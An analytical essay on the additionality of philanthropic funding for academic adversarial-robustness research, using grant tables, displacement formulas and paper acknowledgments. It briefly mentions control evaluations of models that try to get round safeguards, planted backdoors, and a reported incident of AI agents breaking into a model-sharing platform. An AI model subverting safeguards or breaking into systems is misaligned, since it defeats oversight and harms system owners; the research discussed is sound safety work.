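- control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold against a model that was trying to get round them
- backdoors, which researchers plant in a model to see whether safety training removes them
- alternatives to adversarial training
- robust unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model completely

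Coefficient Giving marked all but the last as favourites. An even split across the 21 areas would have given this group of areas about $9.5 million, more than all the earlier university grants in the table combined. But Coefficient Giving did not set a budget for each area, and some of this work goes beyond robustness as described earlier. For example, a control evaluation concerns a model that misbehaves without being fooled by an attacker.

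Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* records a grant of $584,108 over two years from this call, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates the award to May 2025. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* describes a project running from March 2026 to July 2027. The two grants come to about $292,000 and $262,000 a year, more than twice the typical earlier grant.

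The Oxford project concerns latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a language model's internal state during training, rather than its input text, and teach the model to behave safely anyway. Some of these disturbed states could never arise from real text, and training against them can make the model worse at ordinary tasks or too quick to refuse. Li and Gal plan to restrict the training to states that real text could produce.

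Much larger sums have gone to other kinds of safety work. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is about 26 times the total in the table. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records a gift of $3,390,000 to Song's group in June 2025, ten times her robustness grant, to measure how well AI can carry out cyberattacks.

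Staff time may now limit small university grants more than money does. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Reaching that sum would take 91 grants of $330,000. A professor's small proposal may therefore go unanswered because a grantmaker spent the time on a larger one, even though Coefficient Giving had enough money for both.

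### Coefficient Giving's view of its own record

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published shortly before it took that name, argues from the funder's ten years of experience that well-chosen grants can reduce the worst risks from AI. One example is Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking skills from Liang's group at Stanford, which evaluators use before new models come out. Another is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safeguards against models that try to subvert them. The UK's AI Security Institute now does similar work.

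None of the examples is one of the robustness grants in the table. They also mainly show that grantees produced things other people use, not that nobody else would have produced them. Coefficient Giving says that 80% of alumni of MATS, a training programme it supports, go on to work in AI safety and security. But people who apply to such a programme already want to work in the field, and some would have done so without it.

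Coefficient Giving also says it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Two of the reasons it gives have little to do with academic robustness labs. One is that some policy groups may benefit from a particular kind of funder, such as a conservative funder for a conservative group. The other is that many of its top grantees want to limit how much they take from any one donor, so a dollar from a new donor can release roughly another dollar from Good Ventures.

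The funder has an interest in making this case, since the article ends by inviting people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Coefficient Giving reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. This is a reason to check its claims, though not to dismiss them. In the article, it also admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety funding, and says it was glad another fund was already supporting such work.

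### The sums at three levels

The broadest comparison is between total public funding and Open Philanthropy's total over roughly the same years. GARD cost between $63 million and $85 million, if the guess for its missing years is about right. Penn State put the NSF's grant for its Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning at nearly $10 million, which brings the public total to between $73 million and $95 million. Open Philanthropy's grants come to $6.3 million without the three broader ones, or $10.3 million with those counted in full. Both sums include its small grants outside universities.

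On these figures, public funders spent between 7 and 15 dollars for each philanthropic dollar. The periods do not match exactly, because Liang's first grant began before GARD and some later grants may have outlasted it. The public total leaves out ordinary NSF awards, and the comparison leaves out company spending, so philanthropy's real share was probably smaller than in these figures.

Philanthropy looks larger when only university money is compared, because GARD also paid companies. The three known GARD agreements with research institutions, plus the NSF's centre, total about $21 million, and the $6.2 million of philanthropic money in the table is 29% of that. If overhead added 50% to direct research costs for the federal money and 10% for the philanthropic money, about $14.0 million and $5.6 million would be left for research, and the figure would rise to 40%.

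The public total is certainly incomplete. Fifty more ordinary NSF awards of $300,000 each would add $15 million and lower the 29% to 17%. Fifty is only an illustrative number, but the result depends heavily on grants that are hard to count. Nearly a quarter of the philanthropic money went to Tübingen, outside the American university system that the NSF mainly supports. Excluding that money lowers the 29% to 22%.

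For a single laboratory, annual sums are more useful than totals. The Maryland figures below are based on HigherGov's *HR00112020007*.

| Funding | Per year | Left after overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland's GARD agreement | $700,000 | $460,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to MIT | $477,000 | $433,000 |
| One university's equal share of the NSF centre | $333,000 | $222,000 |
| A three-year Open Philanthropy grant of $330,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |

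The last column assumes the overhead rates given above. At those rates, the MIT grant left almost as much for research each year as Maryland's GARD agreement did, although GARD as a whole was many times larger than Open Philanthropy's robustness programme.

The 2017 grant to Liang paid about $334,000 a year and supported about three students, or roughly $111,000 for each, including the other costs that the grant covered. At that price, a typical robustness grant pays for one student and the MIT grant for about four. One student can be half of a new professor's laboratory, compared with a tenth of a laboratory with ten students. If GARD's $63 million to $85 million is spread over five years, the same $110,000 a year is at most 0.9% of the programme's average annual spending. A grant can therefore be a negligible share of the field's funding and still determine whether a small group can take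 on another student.

### Why the ratio does not settle additionality

The ratio shows where the field's money came from, but not what the researchers and the other funders would have done without the grants.

Imagine two fields that each receive $90 million from governments and $10 million from foundations. In the first, the foundations fund new professors whose proposals every agency has rejected, and all $10 million pays for research that would not otherwise have happened. In the second, they fund famous professors who could have raised $8 million of the money elsewhere for the same work, so only $2 million is additional. Philanthropy supplies 10% of the money in both fields, but its additionality is 100% in the first and 20% in the second.

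Open Philanthropy supported both established and early-career researchers. It described its 2017 grant to Liang as one of several planned for "top AI researchers", who generally have other ways to raise money. Liang, Boneh and Song were all members of the NSF's centre, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Early-career researchers have a shorter record to show other funders, so the grants to them look more likely, dollar for dollar, to have led to research that would not otherwise have happened. This is only a presumption, because a promising young researcher may also win a government award, and an established one may have an idea that no agency wants to fund.

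Philanthropy's share of a subject's funding can even fall as its impact grows. Suppose a foundation spends $1 million on a new subject, and the results lead a government agency to spend $20 million on it that the agency would not otherwise have spent. Philanthropy would then supply less than 5% of the subject's funding. If the agency had ignored the results, philanthropy's share would have been 100%, but its effect would have been much smaller.

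## Economic reasoning about the effect of one more grant

Simple arithmetic can show which responses to a grant matter most, and how large displacement would have to be to cancel the grant's effect.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a safety funder gives G dollars for robustness research. For each dollar of the grant, d dollars of other money leave the subject (displacement) and m dollars of other money enter it (leverage). Total spending on robustness then rises by

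G(1 − d + m)

Open Philanthropy's typical grant was $330,000. If d (the share displaced) is 0.6 and m (the share attracted) is 0.1, then $198,000 of other money moves to different subjects and $33,000 of new money comes in, so spending on robustness rises by $165,000, half the grant. With d at 0.9 and m at zero, the same grant would add $33,000. With d at 0.2 and m at 0.3, it would add $363,000, more than the grant itself. These values are only illustrative, because the available measurements of displacement come from other fields.

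For a single project, d often depends mainly on the chance that someone else would have paid. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) takes this approach to a programme that gives children malaria medicine. GiveWell put the chance that another large funder would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. When a reader asked where these numbers came from, GiveWell called them "necessarily subjective guesses" and said staff had occasionally checked whether programmes they turned down found money elsewhere.

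A safety funder could do the same with rejected robustness proposals. If six in ten went ahead at full scale anyway, 0.6 would be a reasonable first guess for d. It might be too low for accepted proposals, which were probably stronger and more attractive to other funders.

Donors can easily overstate their leverage. If a foundation gives $100,000 to a project and the NSF gives $900,000, the foundation can report nine dollars of leverage for each dollar it gave. But the NSF may have wanted to fund the project anyway, and its money may have attracted the foundation's. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor. Leverage is also hard to verify when it depends on a small chance of a large response. If a $330,000 grant had a 1% chance of persuading an agency to start a $10 million programme, the expected leverage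 would be $100,000, or about $0.30 per dollar granted, but no audit could distinguish that 1% chance from no chance.

### What the other money buys instead

If a grant draws other funders' money into robustness research or displaces it, the grant's effect includes the change in what that money buys elsewhere. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives an imaginary example in which a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives. GiveWell once divided the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives, for a cost of $10 per life. Its later method divides only the charity's $5,000 by the 750 additional lives saved, for a cost of about $6.67 per life.

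The same correction works for research. Let a be the value of a displaced dollar in its new use, and b the value of a drawn-in dollar in its old use, both compared with a dollar of robustness research. The net value of the grant, in dollars' worth of robustness research, is

G[1 − d(1 − a) + m(1 − b)]

The table keeps the $330,000 grant, with d at 0.6 and m at 0.1, and sets b at 0.5.

| New use of the displaced money | a | Net value |
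|---|---|---|
| As valuable as robustness research | 1 | $346,500 |
| Half as valuable | 0.5 | $247,500 |
| Worthless to the safety funder | 0 | $148,500 |
| Harmful, at half the rate that robustness helps | −0.5 | $49,500 |

The amount of money displaced is the same in every row, but the net value varies sevenfold. A safety funder might put interpretability research near the top of the table. If it believes faster progress in AI capabilities is dangerous, it might put a project to make models more powerful at the bottom. Two funders could therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory's accounts and still disagree about whether the grant was worthwhile.

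In GiveWell's malaria example, money displaced from the largest alternative funder was about 14% as valuable as the medicine. Under the formula, a grant keeps 83% of its value after displacement in Sokoto and 44% in Togo, so displacement alone makes a grant in Togo about half as valuable as one in Sokoto. GiveWell's overall estimates differ by more, at roughly 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, because the programmes also differ in other ways.

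None of these figures subtracts the value of what the funder could otherwise have done with its $330,000. A grant can have a large net value and still be a poor choice if a better one was available.

### Where displacement can happen

DARPA's budget is the least likely to shrink in response to one more grant. The agency planned GARD years ahead, and a programme manager would have had little reason to cut the budget because one professor was receiving $110,000 a year from another source. A large philanthropic programme could have more influence on what DARPA does next, if officials decided that foundations were already funding the subject adequately. But safety funders' earlier support for the subjects of AI Forge did not stop the government from funding them too.

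Displacement is more likely at the NSF, because a professor with a new grant may not apply there. Suppose the professor drops a $500,000 proposal that had a one-in-four chance of success. The expected loss to the laboratory is $125,000. The NSF gives that money to someone else, and if there is a one-in-five chance that this person also works on robustness, the expected loss to robustness research is $100,000. For a $330,000 grant, d, the fraction displaced, is then about 0.3.

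Overhead reduces the loss. At the rates used earlier, the philanthropic grant leaves $300,000 for research, while $100,000 of federal money leaves about $67,000, so the loss is 22% of what the grant provides. The professor also saves the weeks it would have taken to write the proposal.

Gifts from companies are easier to redirect. A professor can quickly shift an unrestricted gift to another project, and the company may decide next year that a different laboratory needs the money more. If that laboratory also works on robustness, the field loses no funding. A company's own research budget is far too large for one student's stipend to affect it, though the student's findings may.

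The principal investigator's time is harder to replace than money. A professor who can supervise eight students and already has eight cannot use a grant to take on a ninth. The money then changes who pays for a student, or what the student studies. A new professor with room for five students and money for three can use the same grant to add a student. An evaluator can check whether the group grew more after the grant than similar groups that received nothing. Faster growth would be moderate evidence of additionality, since a promising professor may attract several funders at once.

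The effect of another grant also depends on the supply of students. Funding another place adds a researcher if good applicants outnumber funded places, but only moves someone from one laboratory to another if every good applicant already has an offer. Machine learning attracts far more doctoral students than fifteen or so grants could employ, so a robustness grant probably draws most of its students from other parts of machine learning. That reduces research in those areas but still adds to robustness research. A much larger programme might run short of supervisors, and part of its money would then raise the pay of researchers already in the field.

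Most displacement from a single grant probably happens within the laboratory, through the professor's choices about proposals, gifts and students, and those choices leave little public evidence.

### Diminishing returns

A grant that adds $165,000 of research may still add little knowledge if earlier grants have paid for the best opportunities. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with mosquito nets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million should expect to pay $8,000.

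Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that the benefits of research tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of resources brings about the same gain. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million each and ten that cost $10 million each. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each set of ten brings the same benefit, but the first set costs $1 million in total, the second $10 million and the third $100 million.

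Under this rule, adding X dollars to a field that has already received R dollars produces a benefit proportional to ln((R + X)/R). Adding $1 million to a $5 million field gives ln(1.2), or 0.182, while adding it to a $50 million field gives ln(1.02), or 0.020. The million does about nine times as much good in the smaller field.

A field with many funders may also have more displacement, which would further reduce a grant's effect. If d is 0.1 in the small field and 0.6 in the large one, a $1 million grant adds $900,000 of research in the small field and $400,000 in the large one. The benefit is then about 21 times as large in the small field.

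The logarithmic rule breaks down when a field is very new or has few problems left. It makes no sense for a field that has received nothing, and the first grants may buy only tools and training. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. Under the rule, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of the next unit, but in the model it fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted halving.

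The rule also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, or if the most valuable problems are also the hardest. Both may be true of robustness. A general defence would be worth more than dozens of narrow ones, and researchers have tried for many years without finding one. If so, the next million could be worth more than the rule implies, or nothing if the problem has no solution.

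The result also depends heavily on how one defines the field. In 2022 Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks gave adversarial robustness their highest rating for importance and their lowest for neglectedness. But they noted that academics rarely studied large systems, because they lacked the computing power, and that few people worked on attacks whose form isn't known in advance. A grant for either topic may have gone to a subfield with $5 million in funding, within the larger field's $50 million.

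A crowded field can still be worth funding. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, also rates robustness as not very neglected and describes progress as modest. It argues for more work anyway, because many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on other AI systems to train or check the main one, and those other systems could be fooled.

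### Bringing a result forward

If someone else would have made the same discovery later, the grant only made it available sooner. Suppose a defence is equally useful every year for ten years, until newer systems make it obsolete. A grant that creates a defence nobody else would have found adds ten years of use, while one that brings the defence forward by six months adds half a year, or 5% as much.

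A head start accounts for a larger share of a defence's value when results go out of date quickly. If a defence stays useful for only two years, and would become obsolete on the same date with or without the grant, getting it six months earlier provides a quarter of its total value. A head start can also be worth more than this average suggests. If a developer is about to release a dangerous model, a defence that arrives the month before may be worth far more than one that arrives the month after.

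The group that would have made the discovery later also benefits, because it can move on to its next problem. A grant that adds $165,000 of average research pays for about 29 hours of work in a field that spends $50 million a year, or about 12 days in one that spends $5 million. The grant may bring a single paper forward by much more than this, but part of that head start comes from changing the order in which the field solves its problems.

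### Credit is different from counterfactual impact

Two foundations may each be willing to pay for a project that needs only one of them. If either withdrew, the other would cover the cost, so each has zero counterfactual impact. Yet the project exists only because foundations were willing to fund it, so it seems odd to give neither any credit.

If two foundations would each have funded a project without the other, the counterfactual impact of each is zero. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, compares this to the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz, each of whom would have invented it without the other. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit from cooperative game theory. A participant's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. Whichever foundation joins first adds the whole project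 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

Shapley values always add up to the total value achieved, but counterfactual impacts often do not. If a project needs two foundations and would fail if either withdrew, each foundation's counterfactual impact is the project's full value, so the two impacts add up to twice what the project is worth.

| | Counterfactual impact of each funder | Shapley value of each funder |
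|---|---|---|
| Either funder would be enough | 0 | ½ |
| The project needs both | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley value is the same in both rows, although a funder's withdrawal would change nothing in one case and end the project in the other. It is a sensible way to share credit, but it cannot show whether a particular grant made a difference.

Sempere argues that funders should maximise Shapley value. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund one project worth 15 units, or they can separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. If both back the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, compared with 10 for a separate project, but the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Each funder's Shapley value is higher for the separate projects, at 10 compared with 7.5 for the joint one.

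The counterfactual method goes wrong here because each donor takes the other's choice as fixed. If Alice and Bob compare complete plans, they can see that 20 is more than 15 without dividing credit. Comparing complete plans also helps when either of two safety foundations would have paid for a project and nobody else would. Each foundation has zero counterfactual impact alone because the other would have paid, but together they caused the project, since it would not have been funded if both had declined.

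### Whether companies would do the work anyway

A forum post from September 2026 argues that safety research adds almost nothing if companies have commercial reasons to do it themselves. According to the post, a company's first dollars spent on safety are profitable because they prevent scandals, lawsuits and regulation. Later dollars prevent less, and the company stops spending on safety when another dollar would earn more by making its models more capable.

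Suppose that the company wants K dollars' worth of safety research in total. Outsiders produce x dollars' worth, and the company can use a share u of it in place of its own. The company then spends K − ux, and total research is

K − ux + x = K + (1 − u)x

Displacement therefore equals u, the share of the grant's output that the company can use. If the company can use everything that a $330,000 grant produces, it cuts its own spending by $330,000 and total research does not change. If it can use only a fifth, it cuts its spending by $66,000 and total research rises by $264,000. According to the post, the company may also put its savings into more powerful models, which would make the grant slightly harmful.

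The premise fits robustness fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten (13%) were about robustness, which made it the third-largest group. The companies had strong reasons to do this work. Unpredictable chatbots damage a company's reputation, regulators may demand proof of reliability, and customers will not use an unreliable system in surgery or driving.

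Delaney and colleagues suspect that much of this research also goes unpublished, which would make robustness "even less neglected" than it appears from the number of papers. They expect companies to remain less interested in interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and deliberately misaligned models built for study. However, their definition of robustness also includes unusual inputs that no attacker has chosen, so the 13% overstates the share of work on adversarial examples.

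The argument is weaker for research that companies cannot easily use. A mathematical guarantee for a small image classifier does not help secure a chatbot due for release next month, so u is close to zero. Most of Open Philanthropy's early university grants were probably closer to this kind of work than to product security. The post accepts that commercial incentives have had little effect on the value of past safety funding, because they were weak until recently. It says they became much stronger after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

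Counting dollars can also exaggerate the loss when a grant displaces company spending. Suppose a $330,000 grant pays for a public defence that saves three companies $150,000 each. Company spending falls by $450,000, so displacement is more than 100%. Total research spending has fallen, but usable knowledge has probably risen, because everyone now has a public defence instead of three companies each having a secret version of it.

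Outside research can also make companies spend more. The post compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures alarm companies and governments, which then do more about safety until failures become less frequent and the alarm fades. A defence that prevents embarrassing failures could therefore lead a company to do less safety work. A published attack could have the opposite effect, because the company has to respond to it. If so, grants for finding weaknesses would have more leverage than grants for fixing them. This is plausible for attacks on popular products, but a company can patch the published example and leave the underlying weakness alone.

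### How much academia contributes without safety funders

Another argument that one more grant would add little is that universities already do much relevant work for their own reasons. In 2020 the AI researcher Gavin Leech estimated that academia's contribution to AI safety was of at least the same order of magnitude as that of the safety community linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

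Leech started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated what share of their work was relevant to controlling very advanced systems. That share included some research on current safety problems and some meant mainly to make systems more capable. Robustness was his classic example of the overlap, since a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and not very capable. He then assumed that this work was 80% less useful per unit than work aimed directly at advanced AI.

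Academia is so large that its work matters even if only a small share of it is relevant. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, since late 2018. With 90,000 academics and the 80% discount, academia would match 94 dedicated researchers if 0.5% of its work were relevant. With a 98% discount, the share would have to be 5.2%. Leech had low confidence in the particular numbers, and the result depends mostly on the discount.

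Critics objected to counting researchers, because the hardest problems may need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. One guessed that the safety community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better, but had no good way to measure value. This objection is weaker for robustness than for most safety subjects, because thousands of academics are deliberately trying to stop adversarial examples, even if few are thinking about advanced AI.

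Leech's estimate left out companies, which he estimated published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. But according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any major American university in its sample. This compares companies with single universities rather than with academia as a whole, and citations measure attention better than usefulness. Still, the comparison suggests that a count of academics understates how much of the influential work now happens without grants.

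If Leech is right, more people already work in the field than a list of safety organisations would suggest. That reduces the value of funding more of the same research, but it may increase the value of changing what academics study. Suppose a $330,000 grant leads a laboratory to replace ordinary robustness work with work aimed at advanced AI, while its total spending on robustness stays the same. With Leech's 80% discount, the ordinary work was worth $66,000 to the safety funder and the new work is worth $330,000, a gain of $264,000. The formula for added robustness research would put the grant's effect at zero, because total spending did not change.

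## Who else paid for the same laboratories and papers

The list of funders at the end of a research paper is one of the few public traces of a professor's choices about proposals, gifts and students. Comparing a laboratory's papers from before and after a philanthropic grant can show who else was paying for its work, roughly when each funder started, and whether the subject of the research changed.

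The lists of funders leave out amounts. If a paper took one student a year of work and cost $110,000, its acknowledgment would read the same whether a foundation had paid $5,000 or $105,000. Federal agencies generally require researchers to credit them, while Coefficient Giving leaves the choice to the grantee, so the lists probably overstate the role of public money. Authors can also revise a preprint after posting it, so a listed funder may have started supporting the work after the date on the paper.

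### Madry's laboratory at MIT

Open Philanthropy gave its largest robustness grant, $1.43 million over three years, to Aleksander Madry. It published no dates for this grant or for its grants to Zico Kolter and David Wagner, but its dated robustness grants begin in 2021. All three professors had already worked on the subject for years by then.

Madry's laboratory did much to develop adversarial training, the defence that DARPA later treated as the best available. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on the most damaging altered pictures that a step-by-step attack could find. On a standard collection of small photographs, their model correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures and 45.8% of pictures altered by a strong attack. An NSF grant, a Google fellowship and a Sloan Foundation fellowship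 for young scientists supported Madry and two co-authors. Another co-author, Ludwig Schmidt, had a Google PhD fellowship.

Two years later the laboratory had many more funders. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that models are easy to fool partly because they rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. The paper credits six NSF grants, Microsoft, Intel, a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, and a fellowship from the chipmaker Analog Devices.

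DARPA was the next funder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) presents a separate attack for each published defence it covers. Unusually, it lists each author's funding separately. Madry had two NSF awards and DARPA contract HR001120C0015. HR0011 is the code for DARPA's contracting office and the next two digits give the fiscal year, so DARPA signed the contract between October 2019 and September 2020. The date and subject fit DARPA's GARD programme, but the paper does not name it.

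*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (October 2021) acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, the NSF, the US Air Force and the same DARPA contract. The paper describes a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against patches, such as a sticker on a sign. It runs up to a hundred times faster than earlier classifiers of this type, but still takes two to five times as long as an ordinary classifier. DARPA had asked GARD teams to consider physical attacks like these. If the contract belonged to GARD, DARPA was already paying for this kind of work when Open Philanthropy's money arrived.

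The laboratory also found a different use for adversarial examples. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) proposes protecting photographs by adding changes too small to notice. The changes disrupt an image generator's internal processing so that its edits look unrealistic. The authors admit that cropping or rotating a photograph may remove the protection, and that it may fail against later generators. They suggest that developers build future generators to respond to the same changes. The NSF, Open Philanthropy and DARPA supported the work, DARPA through the same contract.

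| Paper | NSF | DARPA | Companies | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 | Yes | No | Google | No |
| Predictive patterns, 2019 | Yes | No | Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Analog Devices | No |
| Attacks on defences, 2020 (Madry only) | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Patches, 2021 | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Photo protection, 2023 | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |

The companies disappear from these lists after 2019, which is consistent with philanthropic money displacing their gifts. But they were already missing from Madry's entry in 2020, before Open Philanthropy appeared. That entry covers only Madry, while the 2019 list also covers the students, so the companies may have been funding particular people. Five papers are also a small part of a large laboratory's output, and the companies may have supported other papers.

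There is slightly better evidence that the grant did not displace NSF money. The 2023 paper credits NSF award DMS-2134108, which is missing from the earlier lists. NSF numbers begin with the fiscal year of the proposal, so someone in the group applied successfully in fiscal 2021, close to the time of Open Philanthropy's grant. The group was still seeking public money then, though it might have sought more without the grant.

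### Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Wagner at Berkeley

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which presents Zico Kolter's best-known defence, lists only one funder, the Bosch Center for AI, part of the German engineering company, which supported Jeremy Cohen. The defence classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, researchers can calculate a limit below which no change to the picture will alter the result, with only a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

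*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), also from Kolter's group, found that adversarial training eventually makes a classifier worse at resisting attacks on new pictures. Of the remedies tried alone, stopping training early worked best. Many of the experiments needed only one or two consumer graphics cards, so the main cost was probably the researchers' time. The paper credits no funder, but somebody must have paid the researchers, so the lack of a credit is poor evidence that a project had no outside money.

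DARPA later also supported work on randomized smoothing. One author of *Smooth-Reduce* (2022), which extends the method, did part of the research as a summer intern at Bosch on a DARPA grant. The paper gives the grant's number as HR11002020006, which looks like a misprint of HR00112020006. Maryland's GARD agreement has the next number, HR00112020007, so this grant probably belonged to GARD too. This shows that the approach could attract public money once Bosch had helped to start it, though it isn't evidence about the finances of Kolter's own laboratory.

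The other funders of *Smooth-Reduce* include the US Department of Agriculture and ARPA-E, the government's energy research agency. Neither is an obvious backer of research on fooling image classifiers, so their grants more likely supported researchers who worked on several subjects. Being listed as a funder therefore does not mean that an organization wanted that particular paper or would have paid for another like it.

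Several years after the smoothing paper, Kolter has another philanthropic backer for adversarial robustness research. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* reports that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's programme is funding Kolter to study why attacks developed for one AI model also work on others. This shows that Open Philanthropy was not the only safety funder interested in Kolter's work, but the new funding came too late to show that another funder would have replaced the original $330,000.

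David Wagner's earlier funding was more varied. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and got round seven, which had made adversarial examples harder to find by the usual calculations but had not eliminated them. The NSF, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation (through a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley) supported the work. Hewlett's money was not safety philanthropy as defined here, so a foundation with a different purpose was willing to help pay for robustness research.

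GARD's rules excluded research on new attacks, so DARPA was a less likely alternative funder for Wagner's work on attacks than for Madry's work on defences. But the NSF had already supported Wagner's work on attacks. The 2018 list does not show whether any of Wagner's earlier funders were still paying when Open Philanthropy made its grant, or whether the grant changed what the group studied.

### Researchers funded early in their careers

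Open Philanthropy also funded younger researchers, including Aditi Raghunathan, Cihang Xie, Robin Jia, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* lists Santurkar's grant as $330,792, dated August 2021. The earlier table of grants omits it, and including it would raise the table's total by 5%, to about $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford the same amount for Tsipras, which suggests that it was funding two similar positions rather than two separately budgeted projects.

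Most of the recipients of these grants, young or established, were already in the field. Counting Santurkar, the known university grants for robustness went to 15 named researchers. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which Kolter's group posted in February 2020, cites work by 12 of them. Of the six younger researchers, it leaves out only Jia, who works on language, while the paper is about image classifiers.

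The overlap is closest among Madry and his collaborators. Schmidt, Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry wrote a 2018 paper with a fifth researcher on how much extra data a robust model needs. Open Philanthropy later gave grants for all four, totaling $2.8 million, or 43% of the enlarged total. The money went to MIT, Stanford and the University of Washington, but the recipients had already worked together on the same subject.

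Xie and Raghunathan had also published defences by early 2018. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, including Xie's, which they discussed with Xie. Raghunathan and Madry commented on a draft of the resulting paper. Open Philanthropy was choosing among people who knew one another's work, so the grants probably did little to bring established researchers into robustness research. Any newcomers were more likely the students the grants paid for.

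A grant could affect whether a researcher stays in a field, even if their papers from before and after it look much the same. Someone finishing a doctorate may take a job at a company, change subject, or become a professor and need money for a first student. Similar papers show that the grant did not bring the researcher into the field, but the researcher might still have left without it.

Younger researchers also had less money of their own than their early papers suggest. In 2017 Madry and colleagues listed Tsipras and Madry together under the same NSF grant and fellowships. Such funding normally stays with the professor when a student leaves, so Madry could keep the old funders and add a new one. New professors usually get some start-up money from their university, which papers rarely acknowledge, but they have to build up outside funding almost from nothing.

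Among the new groups, Xie's at UC Santa Cruz has the clearest record of how it used its money. Xie's second grant from Open Philanthropy was $114,000, for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. This would support both for roughly six months at about $111,000 per student per year, the rate implied by the 2017 grant to Percy Liang. The grant could have let them finish work that would otherwise have stopped, or it could have freed other money in the laboratory. Knowing how the students were funded before and after the grant would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the announcement does not name them.

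Raghunathan wrote the 2018 defence with Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. It appeared in January of that year, six months after Open Philanthropy began a four-year grant to Liang that covered adversarial attacks, among other topics. Raghunathan's own support came in August 2021. Earlier safety philanthropy may therefore have helped to train a researcher it later funded. If so, a comparison that starts in 2021 would treat part of philanthropy's effect as something that would have happened without it.

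Jia's grant shows how misleading it can be to match funders by university, since a new professor gains little from a colleague's contract unless the colleague shares the money. The grant paid for work at the University of Southern California on robustness and on how models perform on data unlike their training data. The university already had a large GARD agreement. According to HigherGov, that agreement was based on a proposal called "LR2 Learning Robust Representations", which the university submitted in April 2019, more than two years before Jia's grant. The record lists no investigator, and nothing in it connects the money to Jia.

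If NSF awards had followed the philanthropic grants, they would not show whether the grants made a difference. The researcher might have been strong enough to win public money anyway, or might have won it only because the philanthropic grant paid for early results. Later awards are also hard to match to people. For example, FindGrants, a commercial search site, lists an NSF award of up to $508,000, running until July 2030, for work on defences against jailbreaks and the security of AI agents made of several parts, but it does not name the investigator. The listing does show that the NSF now funds language-model work that GARD did not require.

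The later careers of applicants whom Open Philanthropy rejected would be better evidence. Acknowledgements don't show what happened to these applicants, because Open Philanthropy has not published a list of them, and any who left the field would have no later robustness papers to check.

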